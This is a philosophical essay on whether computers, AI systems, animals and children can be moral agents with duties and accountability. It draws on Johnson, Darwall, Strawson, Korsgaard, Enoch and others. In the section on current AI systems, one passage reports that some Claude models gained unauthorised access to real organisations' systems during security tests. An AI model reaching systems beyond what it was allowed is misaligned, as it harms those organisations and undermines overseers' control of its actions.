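The fire in Jonathan Edwards's example burned down half a city without doing anything morally evil, and a critic may say that a harmful program does nothing morally evil either. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a fire does not learn. If a program has learned to behave harmfully, the harm comes partly from rules it developed while in use, so we have reason to examine the program as well as its surroundings.

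However, this doesn't explain why an ability to learn should turn harm into moral evil. A bacterium that made people ill would seem to be a moral agent too, if its responses changed with experience. Most people would reject the definition for that reason. Floridi and Sanders might accept the result, since they are willing to count animals as moral agents and wouldn't be saying that the bacterium deserved blame, but "evil" would then mean little more than "harmful".

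### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), denies that computers are moral agents but also denies that they are morally neutral. She sets out five conditions for an action that we can evaluate morally:

1. The agent has mental states such as beliefs and desires, including an intention to act.
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The mental states cause this outward behaviour.
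4. The behaviour has an effect on the world.
5. The effect is on someone who can benefit from it or suffer harm.

Johnson thinks that computers can satisfy all but the first, provided that the third doesn't require the internal states to be mental.

Johnson puts most weight on the intention to act, because she thinks it comes from the agent's freedom. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, who is about to do something dreadful, and each has a gun within reach. John shoots her and Jack doesn't. According to Johnson, the difference is that only John formed an intention to act, and she admits there is something mysterious about this. She also accepts that the behaviour of some programs may not be determined in advance, but says we have no way of knowing whether they are free in the way people are. This uncertainty is a reason to be unsure whether computers can be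 moral agents, but it does not support her stronger conclusion that they never can be.

Johnson's account of what computers are is more persuasive. She says that they have "intentionality", meaning that their designers built them to respond in certain ways to certain inputs, not that they have mental states. When someone uses a computer, the result depends on the designer's purposes, the way the machine works and the user's purposes. Johnson holds that all three deserve moral scrutiny, and she calls computers moral *entities* because their design makes a moral difference.

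She illustrates this with a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who laid the mine meant to kill that child, and nobody else was in the field when it went off. But the mine exploded because somebody designed it to explode under pressure, and it was in the field because soldiers had put it there. If we treated the explosion like a rockfall, we would ignore what these people did to bring it about.

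Johnson says the same of a program that learns, because "it learns as it was programmed to learn". If its designer can't foresee what it will do, then designing it was risky, and the unpredictability doesn't excuse the designer. She therefore thinks that levels of abstraction that separate a machine's behaviour from the people who design and use it are irrelevant to whether computers are moral agents.

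Johnson's remark about learning proves less than she needs. A child also learns in ways that genes and upbringing make possible, but we don't conclude that whatever she does at forty is partly her parents' act. Johnson would presumably say that the grown woman is free and the program is not, but that relies on the mysterious part of her account. Her point about designers doesn't depend on that part, because designers can be responsible for a risky program whether or not it is also an agent.

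### Talk that hides the people responsible

Johnson also thinks it is dangerous to call computers independent moral agents. People may come to believe that technology develops by itself, and then fail to ask who designed a harmful system and whether the designers could have designed it better.

Pope Leo XIV expressed a similar worry to AI researchers at the Vatican on 30 October 2026. Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’* reports that he said giving AI systems rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity". Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* reports that he also asked for clear ways to examine and challenge decisions about developing and using AI. He therefore had in mind the accountability of the people who make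 those decisions.

Legal personhood differs from moral agency. A company is a legal person because the law lets it own property and appear in court, and a newborn is normally a legal person too, although it has no duties. The 2004 account does not imply that a program should have legal rights. But the Pope's worry also applies to the account's vocabulary, since a firm could call its program "accountable" for a loss in the hope of discouraging further questions from customers.

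Floridi and Sanders think that people who create artificial agents have a responsibility for what they create, but they fear that insisting on a human culprit may lead us to blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry describes the "responsibility gap" that may open as computers become more complex and people have less direct control over them.

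Firms might abuse the claim that programs have moral duties, but that wouldn't make the claim false. When the dispute is over which of two uses of a term to adopt, however, it is reasonable to consider the effects of each. Floridi and Sanders could avoid much of the danger by saying that a program was the source of some harm, and reserving "accountable" for those who can answer for it. They would lose very little, since being the source is all they mean by "accountable".

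### Current AI systems

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) adopt the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, but conclude that current AI systems are not agents. They distinguish three kinds of agency and find that these systems have none of them.

A *basic* agent responds flexibly to its surroundings in pursuit of its own goals, as a bacterium does. An *autonomous* agent can also set and revise its goals, choose from a decent range of options and reflect critically on its values. Formosa and colleagues borrow Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. His options are too limited for us to say that he is directing his own life. Their account of *moral* agency starts from Himma's.

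Formosa and colleagues allow that a future system might have a limited kind of moral agency without being conscious. It would have to weigh competing moral considerations in a wide range of new situations, perhaps by combining general principles with what it had learned in training. A toaster with a warning light falls far short of this. Its designer may have added the light to prevent burns, but the toaster doesn't deliberate about anyone's safety before turning it on.

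Their case against current systems rests largely on the premise that these systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives. They say that language models merely react to prompts and cannot change their behaviour on their own. The premise combines two claims, one about how flexibly a system pursues its objectives and one about where those objectives come from.

The claim about flexibility looks wrong for the systems of late 2026. Leo XIV, in *A valuable tool that requires vigilance*, denies that AI systems have a conscience or bear responsibility, but he also describes them as more "cultivated" than "built", since developers do not design every detail. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that some of them had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests, by means nobody had specified. It also reported finding no evidence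 of goals beyond the assigned task. The models' behaviour was not rigid, although in these cases the objective came from outside.

Something can be an agent even if its objective comes from outside. An employee who spends all day on a task her manager chose is acting all day. Formosa and colleagues could reply that she took the job for reasons of her own, whereas training gave the model its whole tendency to pursue tasks. This is a real difference, but natural selection gave the bacterium its tendencies too. To exclude the model, they would therefore need something like Barandiaran and colleagues' account of why a bacterium's goals are its own, since they can no longer appeal to the rigidity of programs.

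Such a model meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria for an agent when we observe it as its users do. It responds to instructions, can take many steps without a further prompt and changes its approach when something fails. It is also a moral agent at that level, because it can do harm. But if we could also observe its weights (the numbers adjusted in training) and all the text it is working from, we would see the same rule operating on more and more text, provided the weights stayed fixed during the task. The model would then no longer count as adaptive, for the same reason as Menace.

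We can't tell whether the model is a moral agent under Himma's definition until we know whether any of its internal states are beliefs or desires. On Johnson's account, the model is clearly not a moral agent, but we should examine how it behaves, how its makers trained it and how the testers set up the test.

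## Having a duty and being accountable for breaking it

Floridi and Sanders think that a program can do evil without deserving blame, whereas Himma thinks that anything with moral duties is accountable for whether it fulfils them. Himma's view implies that a being nobody could ever fairly blame has no duties. If he is wrong, such a being might still do wrong.

### What "subject to morality" can mean

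A woman who is going away for a week buys a machine to feed her cat. The machine jams and the cat goes hungry. She can judge the machine against a standard, because it was supposed to release food twice a day, but it had no obligation to feed the cat. Next time she asks a neighbour, who promises to do it, so he has an obligation. If the cat goes hungry again, she can ask him why. If a car knocked him down on the way to her flat and he spent the week in hospital, she was still entitled to ask, but he doesn't deserve blame. He would deserve it if he simply hadn't bothered to feed the cat.

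When we say that a being is subject to morality, we may therefore mean that we can judge its conduct by a moral standard, that it has obligations, that others may call on it to answer for what it does, or that it can deserve blame. The machine doesn't clearly meet even the first description. In the thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler points out that when we say a malfunctioning computer is doing the wrong thing, we mean only that it isn't performing its function. It was bad that the cat went hungry, but saying so isn't the same as saying that anyone acted wrongly.

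Definitions of "moral agent" often combine these ideas. Semler complained that Haksar's does, and makes a similar complaint about Gary Watson's. Watson defines moral agents as able to act competently in moral matters. He adds that they are autonomous and answerable to others, but doesn't say whether this is part of being a moral agent or only helps someone to be a competent one. *When is any agent a moral agent?* (2013) explicitly ties moral agency to whether we can appropriately hold the agent responsible. Gudmunsen also requires responsibility, but notes that some philosophers don't.

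Being called to answer is also different from deserving blame, as the example of the woman's neighbour shows. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* calls the first *answerability* and the second *liability*, and argues that answerability works in much the same way in morality as in law. A court may require a defendant to answer a charge and then acquit her because she has a good answer.

### Watson's two kinds of responsibility

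Watson is better known for a distinction he drew in 1996, in reply to Susan Wolf. Wolf had imagined a man called JoJo, whose father, a sadistic dictator, raised him to be the same. JoJo imprisons and tortures his subjects and is happy to be the sort of person who does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* entry explains that Wolf thought it might be unfair to hold JoJo responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to appreciate that what he does is wrong.

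On Watson's distinction, JoJo's cruelty is *attributable* to him because it comes from his own values and shows what he stands for. Watson considers attributing cruelty to someone a serious moral judgement. A further question is whether JoJo is also *accountable*, meaning that others may demand better conduct from him and treat him adversely if he doesn't comply. Adverse treatment has to be fair, so accountability may have conditions that attributability lacks. Watson suggests, for example, that we should perhaps blame someone less if squalid circumstances made it overwhelmingly difficult for them to learn to respect the relevant standards.

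Watson also used a lighter example, which the philosophy blog The Fourth Heaven (2008) discusses. Peter van Inwagen had accused a colleague of inconsistency for denying that anyone is morally responsible and then calling the theft of his own books "shoddy". If Watson is right, the colleague can reply that he was appraising what the thief did, and that holding the thief accountable requires something more.

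Attributionists think that attributability is enough for accountability, so we may blame people for conduct that reflects their own judgements even if they couldn't have known it was wrong. Some of them compare blame to protest, and JoJo's prisoners are surely entitled to protest whether or not he can see their point. But this comparison doesn't remove Wolf and Watson's main worry, which was about the harm that blame does to the person blamed. People can protest against an injustice without thinking that anyone deserves to suffer for it.

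### Shoemaker's three kinds

David Shoemaker divides responsibility into three kinds, according to what we are assessing when we respond to someone. Talbert (2016), in *Responsibility from the Margins*, a review of Shoemaker's book of the same title, describes them as follows:

| Kind of responsibility | What we assess | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The person's character | Admiration and disdain |
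| Answerability | Her judgement about reasons | Approval and disapproval, or her own pride and regret |
| Accountability | Her regard for other people | Gratitude and anger |

Answerability and accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, require different abilities. To be answerable, a person must be able to see reasons against what she did, so that it makes sense to ask why she did it rather than not. To be accountable, she must be able to take up another person's point of view or feel what he feels, because someone who is angry at her for slighting him is demanding that she acknowledge the hurt.

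Imagine a normally kind woman with a mild intellectual disability who, on a whim, joins in when some strangers laugh at her friend's stammer. Shoemaker thinks that a whim can show a lack of regard without showing anything about a person's character, so the laughter need not be attributable to her. If her disability makes it hard for her to weigh reasons, it would also be somewhat unfair to criticise her judgement. But once her friend tells her, she can feel how much she has hurt him, so he can fairly be angry and expect her to feel it. She is accountable to him without being responsible in either of the other ways.

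Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In one of Shoemaker's examples, George misses all his wife Martha's hints and gives her the flowers she likes least every anniversary. In another, he is having several affairs. Martha is quietly disappointed about the flowers but swings a golf club at him over the affairs, and Shoemaker thinks she is holding him responsible in two different ways. Smith replies that the affairs are simply a worse failing. If Martha finally lost her temper about the flowers, nothing about George would have changed, so her anger could hardly give him a new kind of responsibility.

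Smith's reply works well for George, who has the same abilities in both stories, but less well for the woman who laughed. Smith could say that the woman's laughter reflected a judgement that her friend's feelings didn't matter much, and that the woman is answerable for this judgement even if she never consciously made it. But Smith also says that it must be reasonable to expect a person to defend such a judgement, and the woman may be unable to defend hers. It seems better to accept that someone can be open to one kind of demand and not to another, whether or not we call these different kinds of responsibility.

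### Excuses and exemptions

On a crowded train, someone pushes a man and his heel comes down on your foot. You are angry until you see that he was pushed. According to *Freedom and Resentment* (Strawson, 1963), your anger stops because resentment responds to ill will or indifference as well as to injury. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way.

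P. F. Strawson groups "He was pushed" with pleas such as "He didn't know" and "It was the only way". Such pleas show that someone could have caused the injury and still had as much regard for you as you are entitled to demand. They don't suggest that demanding that regard from him was a mistake. The man on the train is still a responsible person, and you will still expect him to watch where he steps when nobody is pushing him.

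Philosophers now call these pleas *excuses*, a term that comes from Watson. The label covers rather different cases. If somebody pushed the man, his movement, as *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* puts it, displayed no will at all. It was no more his act than a knee jerk. A passenger who knowingly treads on your foot as she lunges to catch a falling toddler has acted, and was right to. Neither of them showed you any disregard, but only she had to weigh your foot against something else.

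Suppose that a man stamps on your foot during a psychotic episode because he believes you have come to kill him. Unlike the man who was pushed, he has acted, because his belief and his wish to escape explain what he did. But his belief may differ from an ordinary mistake, which would give him an excuse. Someone who makes an ordinary mistake can usually see it when we point it out, and then apologises, whereas this man may be unable to take in anything you tell him while the episode lasts.

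Strawson says that such a case invites us to see the man himself differently, not just the injury. We stop resenting him, and we stop expecting of him what we expect of other passengers. We take what Strawson calls the *objective attitude*, which means seeing someone as a person to manage, treat or perhaps avoid. This attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love, but it rules out reasoning or quarrelling with him, except as a pretence. He is usually called *exempt* from blame. Strawson thinks young children are exempt too.

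Strawson adds that, to the extent that we see someone in this way, we don't see him as subject to the kind of demands we call moral obligations. If Strawson is right, an exemption removes a person's obligation as well as the blame, while an excuse leaves the obligation in place.

But an exemption may be temporary or partial. The Open University explains that Strawson separates people we briefly don't regard as fully responsible from people we exempt because of who or how they are. A single psychotic episode seems to be a temporary case, although the psychiatric patient in Strawson's own example is someone he considers beyond hope. The man on the train may also know, even during the episode, that he mustn't take his sister's purse, in which case he isn't exempt for taking it. *Moral and Criminal Responsibility* adds that whether we can call someone to answer depends on his abilities when we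 ask him as well as when he acted. It would be pointless to ask the man for an explanation on the train, but a month later he may be able to explain that he was ill.

### The case that duties bring accountability

John Stuart Mill wrote that we don't call an act wrong unless we think the person ought to be punished for it, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by his own conscience. Stephen Darwall defends a similar principle in *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, which is that a morally obligatory act is the kind of act it would be blameworthy to omit without an excuse. In the 3:AM interview *From the Second Person*, he adds that someone who omitted it without an adequate excuse would have reason to feel guilty. Darwall regards this as a truth about the concept of obligation, not a finding about how people behave.

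The principle explains how an obligation differs from a good idea. The owner can complain if the neighbour doesn't feed the cat, because he promised to. It would be kind of him to brush it too, but she can't complain if he doesn't. If somebody told him that he was morally obliged to brush the cat, but that nobody could object if he left it unbrushed for no reason and he needn't feel bad about it, he might fairly ask how this obligation differed from a good idea.

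Darwall allows for obligations that we owe to nobody in particular. When the neighbour breaks his promise to feed the cat, he is accountable to its owner personally, and she can forgive him. But he is also accountable to the moral community, so a stranger who hears about the hungry cat can disapprove too.

Whether Darwall's principle implies that every being with duties is accountable depends on what counts as an excuse. A two-year-old who bites her brother to get his toy truck has no excuse in Strawson's sense, since nobody pushed her and she knew it would hurt. If biting him breached a duty, the principle implies that she would deserve blame. She doesn't deserve blame, so she had no such duty. But if "excuse" also covers exemptions, being two is an excuse, and the principle is consistent with her having a duty that she could never be to blame for breaking.

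Darwall's principle supports Himma's view only if "excuse" is read in the narrower sense, which also fits what Darwall says elsewhere. In *Bipolar Obligation*, he connects accountability with a standing to make legitimate demands and to have others make them of oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Watson argued that it makes sense to demand something of a person only if she can understand the demand. If obligations are moral demands, a child who can't yet understand such demands can't have any obligations. A philosopher who rejects the premise that obligations are demands has no reason to accept this argument.

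### A duty that nobody has standing to enforce

A man promised his dying mother that he would look after her grave. Years later it is covered in brambles, because he prefers to spend his weekends fishing. Strangers would be meddling if they told him off. His sister wouldn't be meddling, but she made the same promise and hasn't visited the grave either, so she would be a hypocrite. So perhaps nobody has standing to blame him, but most people would still say he ought to have kept his promise.

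On Darwall's principle, this man can be accountable for breaking his duty even though nobody is in a position to complain. *The Second-Person Standpoint*, a review of Darwall's book of that name, stresses that on his view some demands are in force although nobody has made them. Smith similarly says that a responsible person is open to demands for justification *in principle*, even if nobody is in a position to make them. The man can also reproach himself, which is the last punishment on Mill's list.

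The obstacle to the sister's blaming her brother lies in her, not in him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think a hypocrite can regain her standing to blame others by starting to blame herself as well. If the sister did that, she could blame her brother, although nothing about him would have changed. With the two-year-old, the obstacle is what the child can't yet understand, so no such change in her parents would make it fair for them to blame her as they would blame an adult. The neglected grave is therefore no counterexample to Darwall's principle. A counterexample would be a being that has a duty although nobody, however well placed, could fairly blame it.

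### The case that some wrongdoers are not accountable

Some philosophers start from reasons instead of demands. On this view, what someone ought to do depends on the reasons there are, and how others may respond if she does something else is a separate question. The bite hurts the little girl's brother, and this counts against biting him whether or not anyone may complain about it. J. J. C. Smart, for example, thought the point of holding people responsible was to give them a motive to behave better. An act could then be wrong even if blaming anyone for it would do no good.

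Smart's view separates wrong acts from acts that it is *useful* to blame. Darwall's principle is about acts for which people *deserve* blame, so Smart's view is an objection to it only if we also accept that deserving blame is just a matter of blame being useful. The unbrushed cat also poses some difficulty for the idea that obligations depend only on reasons. The neighbour has a reason to brush it, and perhaps no good reason not to, yet he doesn't seem obliged to. A defender of that idea must either accept that he is obliged or say what else turns a reason into an obligation.

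Semler argues more directly, by distinguishing two types of moral agent. A *deontic* moral agent's actions can be morally right or wrong, and a *responsible* moral agent can also be accountable for its actions. One of Semler's examples of an agent who is deontic but not responsible is Lennie in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, a man with a severe mental disability who unintentionally kills animals and eventually a woman. Lennie knows to some extent that he has done wrong, but Semler thinks he isn't responsible for it.

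Semler argues partly from individual acts. Suppose that someone forces Kanav to steal a colleague's dog. We might not hold Kanav responsible, but we would still say that the theft was wrong. Semler reasons that if acts can be wrong without the agent being responsible for them, there can be agents who are capable only of such acts. This doesn't follow from Kanav's case, because he has an excuse, and we accept excuses from people whom we normally hold to account. Semler calls it implausible that merely doing wrong should require the more sophisticated capacity to be responsible, but the dispute is about whether doing wrong requires less than being responsible.

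Semler's example of a child is stronger. When Suzie punches a classmate, we say that it was wrong, and we seem to mean it. We can't be saying so just to teach her, because, as Semler points out, she is imaginary. A follower of Darwall could reply that a child old enough to do wrong is also old enough to be a little accountable, which is why her teacher asks her to explain herself and apologise. Semler accepts that responsibility comes in degrees, but not that an act can be partly open to moral judgement. Both views may be true, since a small degree of responsibility could be enough to make a child's acts fully open to moral judgement. If so, Suzie has duties and is partly accountable for them, much as Himma would expect. Lennie is harder to explain in this way if, as Semler thinks, he is not responsible at all.

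### Whether "ought implies can" excludes dogs

A prisoner locked in his cell hears a child drowning outside. He has no duty to pull her out, because he can't. Philosophers express this as *ought implies can*, meaning that if someone ought to do something, they are able to do it. The principle is plausible but can be disputed. If a man gambles away on Monday the money he owes on Tuesday, he can't pay when the debt is due, but his creditor will hardly agree that he no longer ought to. Defenders of the principle can answer that he ought to have kept the money, which he was able to do.

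The principle appears to offer a quick proof that only beings able to follow moral requirements have duties:

1. A being has a duty only if it is able to do what the duty requires.
2. A dog can't do what moral duties require, because it doesn't understand them.
3. So a dog has no moral duties.

The second step is false as it stands. If the duty is not to bite the postman, a dog can do what it requires, and most dogs do. But a dog presumably can't hold back *because* biting him would be wrong. Kant contrasted doing what duty requires with doing it because duty requires it. His example was a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price only because it is good for business. Semler's example is a toddler who shares his toys only so that he can play with the others. Both do what is required for some other reason, but the shopkeeper is at least able to do it because it is required.

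To exclude the dog, we need the stronger principle that a being has a duty only if it can do the required thing *because it is required*. This does not follow from "ought implies can". The prisoner has no duty to rescue the child because nothing he can do will get her out of the water, but the dog can leave the postman alone despite its ignorance.

One argument for the stronger principle appeals to fairness. Semler suggests that it would be unfair to hold agents to moral standards if they had no moral concepts with which to understand those standards. That is a good reason not to blame such agents, because blame can hurt. But having a duty that nobody ever held against it wouldn't be unfair to the dog. The appeal to fairness shows only that the dog isn't accountable. To conclude that it has no duties either, we also need Darwall's principle, with "excuse" in the narrower sense, so the argument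 doesn't independently support the link between duties and accountability.

A better argument starts from Himma's idea that moral standards should guide those who are subject to them. A dog can't use a moral standard to guide what it does, but its owner can, by keeping the dog on a lead. So it is natural to say that the owner has the duty to protect the postman. This argument is about having duties, not about deserving blame, so it doesn't depend on Darwall's principle.

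It is more plausible that having a duty requires a general ability to recognise moral requirements and act on them than that it requires the ability to recognise that particular duty. JoJo can't see that he ought not to torture people, but he may show the general ability when he keeps a promise to a friend because he gave his word. He would then have a duty not to torture anyone, while a dog, which lacks the ability altogether, would have no duties. If JoJo had to be able to see that he ought not to torture people in order to have a duty not to do it, he would have no such duty, and his prisoners would be victims of a misfortune, like people attacked by a bear, which is very hard to believe.

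If Wolf is right that it would be unfair to blame JoJo for torturing people, then JoJo has a duty and isn't to blame for breaking it. Darwall could accept this by counting JoJo's upbringing as an excuse, but it isn't an excuse in Strawson's sense, because it doesn't show that JoJo had any regard for his prisoners. If the upbringing exempts JoJo instead, then he has a duty for which he isn't accountable, which Himma's account rules out. Himma would have to say either that we may blame JoJo or that JoJo had no duty to stop.

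## Whether being an agent already brings moral requirements

If JoJo has a duty not to torture people, even though he can't see that he does, something must explain why. *Constitutivists* say he has this duty because he is an agent. They think the features that make a being an agent also explain why moral requirements apply to it. If this is true of every agent, Himma was wrong to think that dogs act without having duties.

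Constitutivists often compare acting with chess. Someone who moves her rook diagonally can't defend the move by saying that she doesn't care about the rule, because a person who ignores the rules isn't playing chess. Acting is supposed to differ from chess in that she can't give it up. Leffler (2019) notes in *The Constitution of Constitutivism* that the view promises an answer to the question "Why be moral?" and to several kinds of scepticism about morality. It starts from acting, which even a sceptic does. But constitutivists have to show both that moral requirements follow from the nature of agency and that agency isn't optional.

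### Gewirth's argument from purposes to rights

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth offered an argument that every agent is supposed to have to accept from her own point of view. Suppose a woman is digging her garden because she wants to grow potatoes. According to Gewirth, she is committed to reasoning like this:

1. I am acting for a purpose, which is to grow potatoes.
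2. I regard this purpose as good, or I wouldn't be trying to achieve it.
3. I couldn't pursue this or any other purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must value those too.
4. I must therefore claim a right to them, which means holding that other people ought not to take them from me.
5. I claim this right because I am an agent with purposes. Every other agent can say the same, so I must grant them all the same right.

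Gewirth thinks an agent contradicts herself if she refuses to take the last step of his argument. Taking that step commits her to a duty not to lock up her neighbour or poison his water.

"Good" in the second step means worth having or doing, not morally good. A burglar regards the jewels as good in this sense. Davidson's example of a man who drinks paint without ever believing it worth doing suggests that even this may be too strong, but Gewirth could probably rely on the weaker claim that something about the paint appealed to the man. The third step also seems fairly safe. A smoker might be glad if somebody hid her cigarettes, but she still needs health and freedom to do anything else, including giving up smoking.

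Critics most often reject the fourth step. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre objected that needing something doesn't entitle anyone to it, and that people can claim rights only where social rules establish those rights. Suppose two lost walkers each need water to survive and find a bottle with enough for one. Each will try to get it, but neither has to think the other would do wrong by drinking it. In Darwall's terms, claiming a right requires the standing to make a demand, and thirst alone doesn't seem to give either walker that standing.

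Gewirth argued that the gardener can't avoid claiming the right. If she denies that others ought to leave her freedom and well-being alone, she accepts that they may take them away, while also holding that she must have them. But this "must" expresses only how badly she needs them. A walker who says "I must have that water" can consistently admit that no rule forbids someone else to drink it. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), also questioned whether an agent has to think of herself as making rules for other people. If she doesn't, she neither forbids them to interfere nor permits them to.

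Gewirth's defenders reply that the right in the fourth step isn't yet a moral right, because the gardener claims it only from her own point of view and for the sake of her own purposes. This makes the fourth step easier to accept, but the fifth then fails. If she means only that her purposes give her reason to want others to leave her alone, then she only has to grant that her neighbour's purposes give him reason to want the same from her. She can grant that and still lock him in his shed. To get a duty out of the fifth step, Gewirth needs the gardener to claim something that binds other people whatever their purposes, and the first three steps don't commit her to that.

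### Korsgaard on being the author of one's movements

Christine Korsgaard, who defends a Kantian view in *Self-Constitution* (2009), begins by asking, as McAdam did about the causal theory, what makes a movement the person's own and not just the effect of something in her. Suppose a driver nearly knocks a cyclist off her bike, and when she catches up with him at the lights she feels an urge to kick his door. She can notice the urge and ask herself whether to act on it. If she kicks the door, she does so on a principle, perhaps that of paying back people who endanger her. By adopting the principle, she makes herself the author of the kick. Korsgaard calls this *self-constitution* because she thinks a person becomes a complete, unified self by choosing, rather than being one before she chooses.

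Kohler (2021) explains how this is supposed to lead to morality. The principles that unify an agent are Kant's hypothetical imperative, to take the means to our ends, and his categorical imperative, to act only on principles we could will as laws for everyone. Acting well is constituting oneself well, and a person who does that functions well as a rational agent and is therefore a good person.

It isn't obvious why the principles have to be laws for *everyone*. Korsgaard argues that a principle must cover more than the present occasion, since adopting a principle that applied only to this urge would be no different from giving in to it. That seems right, but it shows only that an agent's principles must be general, and a salesman who lies whenever it pays has a general principle. To exclude him, Korsgaard maintains that reasons are *public*, so that a consideration counts as a reason for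 him only if other rational agents could accept it as one. This is the hardest part of the argument to believe, because the salesman knows that his customers wouldn't accept his profit as a reason for lying to them, and he still seems able to act on it.

Korsgaard's view also seems to make wrongdoing impossible. If breaking the rules of chess means that one isn't playing, then breaking the rules of agency should mean that one isn't acting, and nobody could blame a murderer for what he did. Korsgaard answers that a bad action is a defective action, much as a house with a leaking roof is a defective house. The murderer counts as acting because the standard applies to him, whether or not he meets it. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the comparison with chess less useful, because someone who has reason to worry about ceasing to be an agent may not mind being a defective one.

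### Animals that act without being bound

Korsgaard treats dogs as agents but does not conclude that they have duties. *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (Korsgaard 2022) describes animals as beings that take what is good for them as the ends of their actions, so a dog that digs up a bone is acting. Its instincts play the role that principles play for a person, since they belong to its own nature and determine how it responds to the smell of the bone. Kohler distinguishes two degrees of self-determination in this account. The dog determines its movements through its instincts, while a person can also determine which principles she will act on.

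Korsgaard (2010) argues in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality* that animals lack *normative self-government*, the capacity to be moved to act by the thought that one ought to. She thinks that biologists who see the beginnings of morality in the altruistic behaviour of apes have paid too little attention to the form of moral motivation. An ape that shares its food may, like Kant's shopkeeper, be doing the right thing for some reason other than the thought that it ought to.

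Korsgaard also denies that this makes human beings superior to other animals. Moral standards don't apply to a dog's actions, so criticizing a dog for lacking virtue makes no more sense than criticizing a tennis player for not scoring goals. Although Korsgaard is a Kantian, she thinks that we owe duties to animals, as we do to any creature for whom things can be good or bad, whereas Haksar's Kantians thought that only persons are owed anything for their own sakes.

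### Michael Smith on the ideal agent

Michael Smith tries to derive moral requirements from the causal theory of action. Davis (2016) sets out his argument in *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* To understand what a toaster or a burglar is, you have to know roughly what makes a good one, and Smith thinks the same is true of an agent. Since the causal theory explains acts by beliefs and desires, on this view a good agent is good at knowing the world and at getting what they want for its own sake.

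These abilities can conflict. Suppose a father wants to believe that his son is innocent, whatever the evidence. If he is good at getting what he wants, he will believe it even when the evidence shows that his son is guilty, and then he is bad at knowing the world. Smith thinks an ideal agent would avoid the conflict by having a stronger desire not to interfere with his own thinking. He would also want to protect his future thinking and keep his ability to think. He and other people depend on each other not to interfere, so Smith says it would be arbitrary for him to care only about his own rational capacities. Smith concludes that we are all obliged not to interfere with anyone's use of their rational capacities, and to do what we can to help people have them.

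The two obligations can conflict. If a woman is about to take a drug that will damage her mind, stopping her would protect her capacities but interfere with her present use of them. Davis argues that we should at least presume in favour of not interfering. Davis also acknowledges that the move from oneself to others has long been controversial. It doesn't seem arbitrary for the father to treat his own future thinking differently from a stranger's. Smith replies that the father would have reason to protect his capacities even if using them changed him so much that he became a different person. But he would still be protecting the continuation of his own thinking, which he would not be doing if he protected a stranger's capacities.

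### Agents and shmagents

In 2006 David Enoch raised an objection meant to work even if moral requirements do follow from the nature of agency. He imagined a *shmagent*, a being very like an agent but without the aim said to define agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that he isn't really acting unless he aims to constitute himself, he can reply: "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." He is content to be a shmagent and wants to know why he should be an agent instead.

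The rules of chess give someone a reason to move her rook in straight lines only if she has a reason to play chess, and the rules don't supply that reason. Enoch thinks that what defines agency likewise matters only if we have a reason to be agents. That reason would have to come from somewhere else, so constitutivism couldn't be the whole explanation of why anything binds us. He means this objection to apply whichever aim a constitutivist attributes to agents. *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency* (Walden 2018) mentions two alternatives to Korsgaard's. David Velleman thinks agents aim to understand themselves, and Paul Katsafanas thinks they must constantly overcome challenges.

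Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that nobody can step outside agency to ask whether to take part in it, as they can with chess. Playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to start are all exercises of agency. So is asking whether there is any reason to be an agent, since agency in the full sense is the capacity to respond to reasons, ask for them and give them. A shmagent who argues with us is therefore already an agent. A being that really was indifferent to reasons couldn't object to anything, even if it could recite Enoch's objection.

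People can stop being agents for a while, for example by taking a sleeping pill, but deciding to take the pill is something an agent does. Enoch suggests that someone who can't leave agency might still take part in it half-heartedly and under protest. Ferrero answers that a man forced at gunpoint to play chess might only pretend to play, but nobody can pretend to act without acting, because pretending is an act.

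Enoch defended his objection in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010), arguing that replies like Ferrero's refute an imaginary opponent and leave the problem unsolved. Suppose a philosopher publishes a paper arguing that writing papers is bad for the mind. Her position is awkward, but her argument may be good, and everyone else who writes papers still needs to answer it. In the same way, *we* can wonder why we should care about what makes us agents, even if no shmagent could raise the question. For all Ferrero has shown, the defining features of agency may be as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have.

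Ferrero's reply shows that the comparison with chess is misleading. But being unable to stop humming doesn't give a man a reason to hum in tune. Ferrero could rightly say that agency is different because we use it to decide what we have reason to do, including whether to go on being agents. But he concedes that an agent who asks whether she has reason to be one might find that she has none. Ferrero also doesn't try to derive particular moral requirements from agency, so even if his reply succeeds, it doesn't show that anyone has a moral duty.

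### A dilemma about dogs

A dog is something like a real shmagent. It chases things, finds its way round fences and learns which door leads to the kitchen, but it doesn't aim to constitute itself or ask for reasons. Ferrero accepts that such beings could exist, including what Harry Frankfurt called a "wanton", a creature that doesn't care which of its desires moves it. They don't threaten Ferrero's argument, because they don't ask for reasons, but they are a problem for anyone who thinks that agency brings moral requirements.

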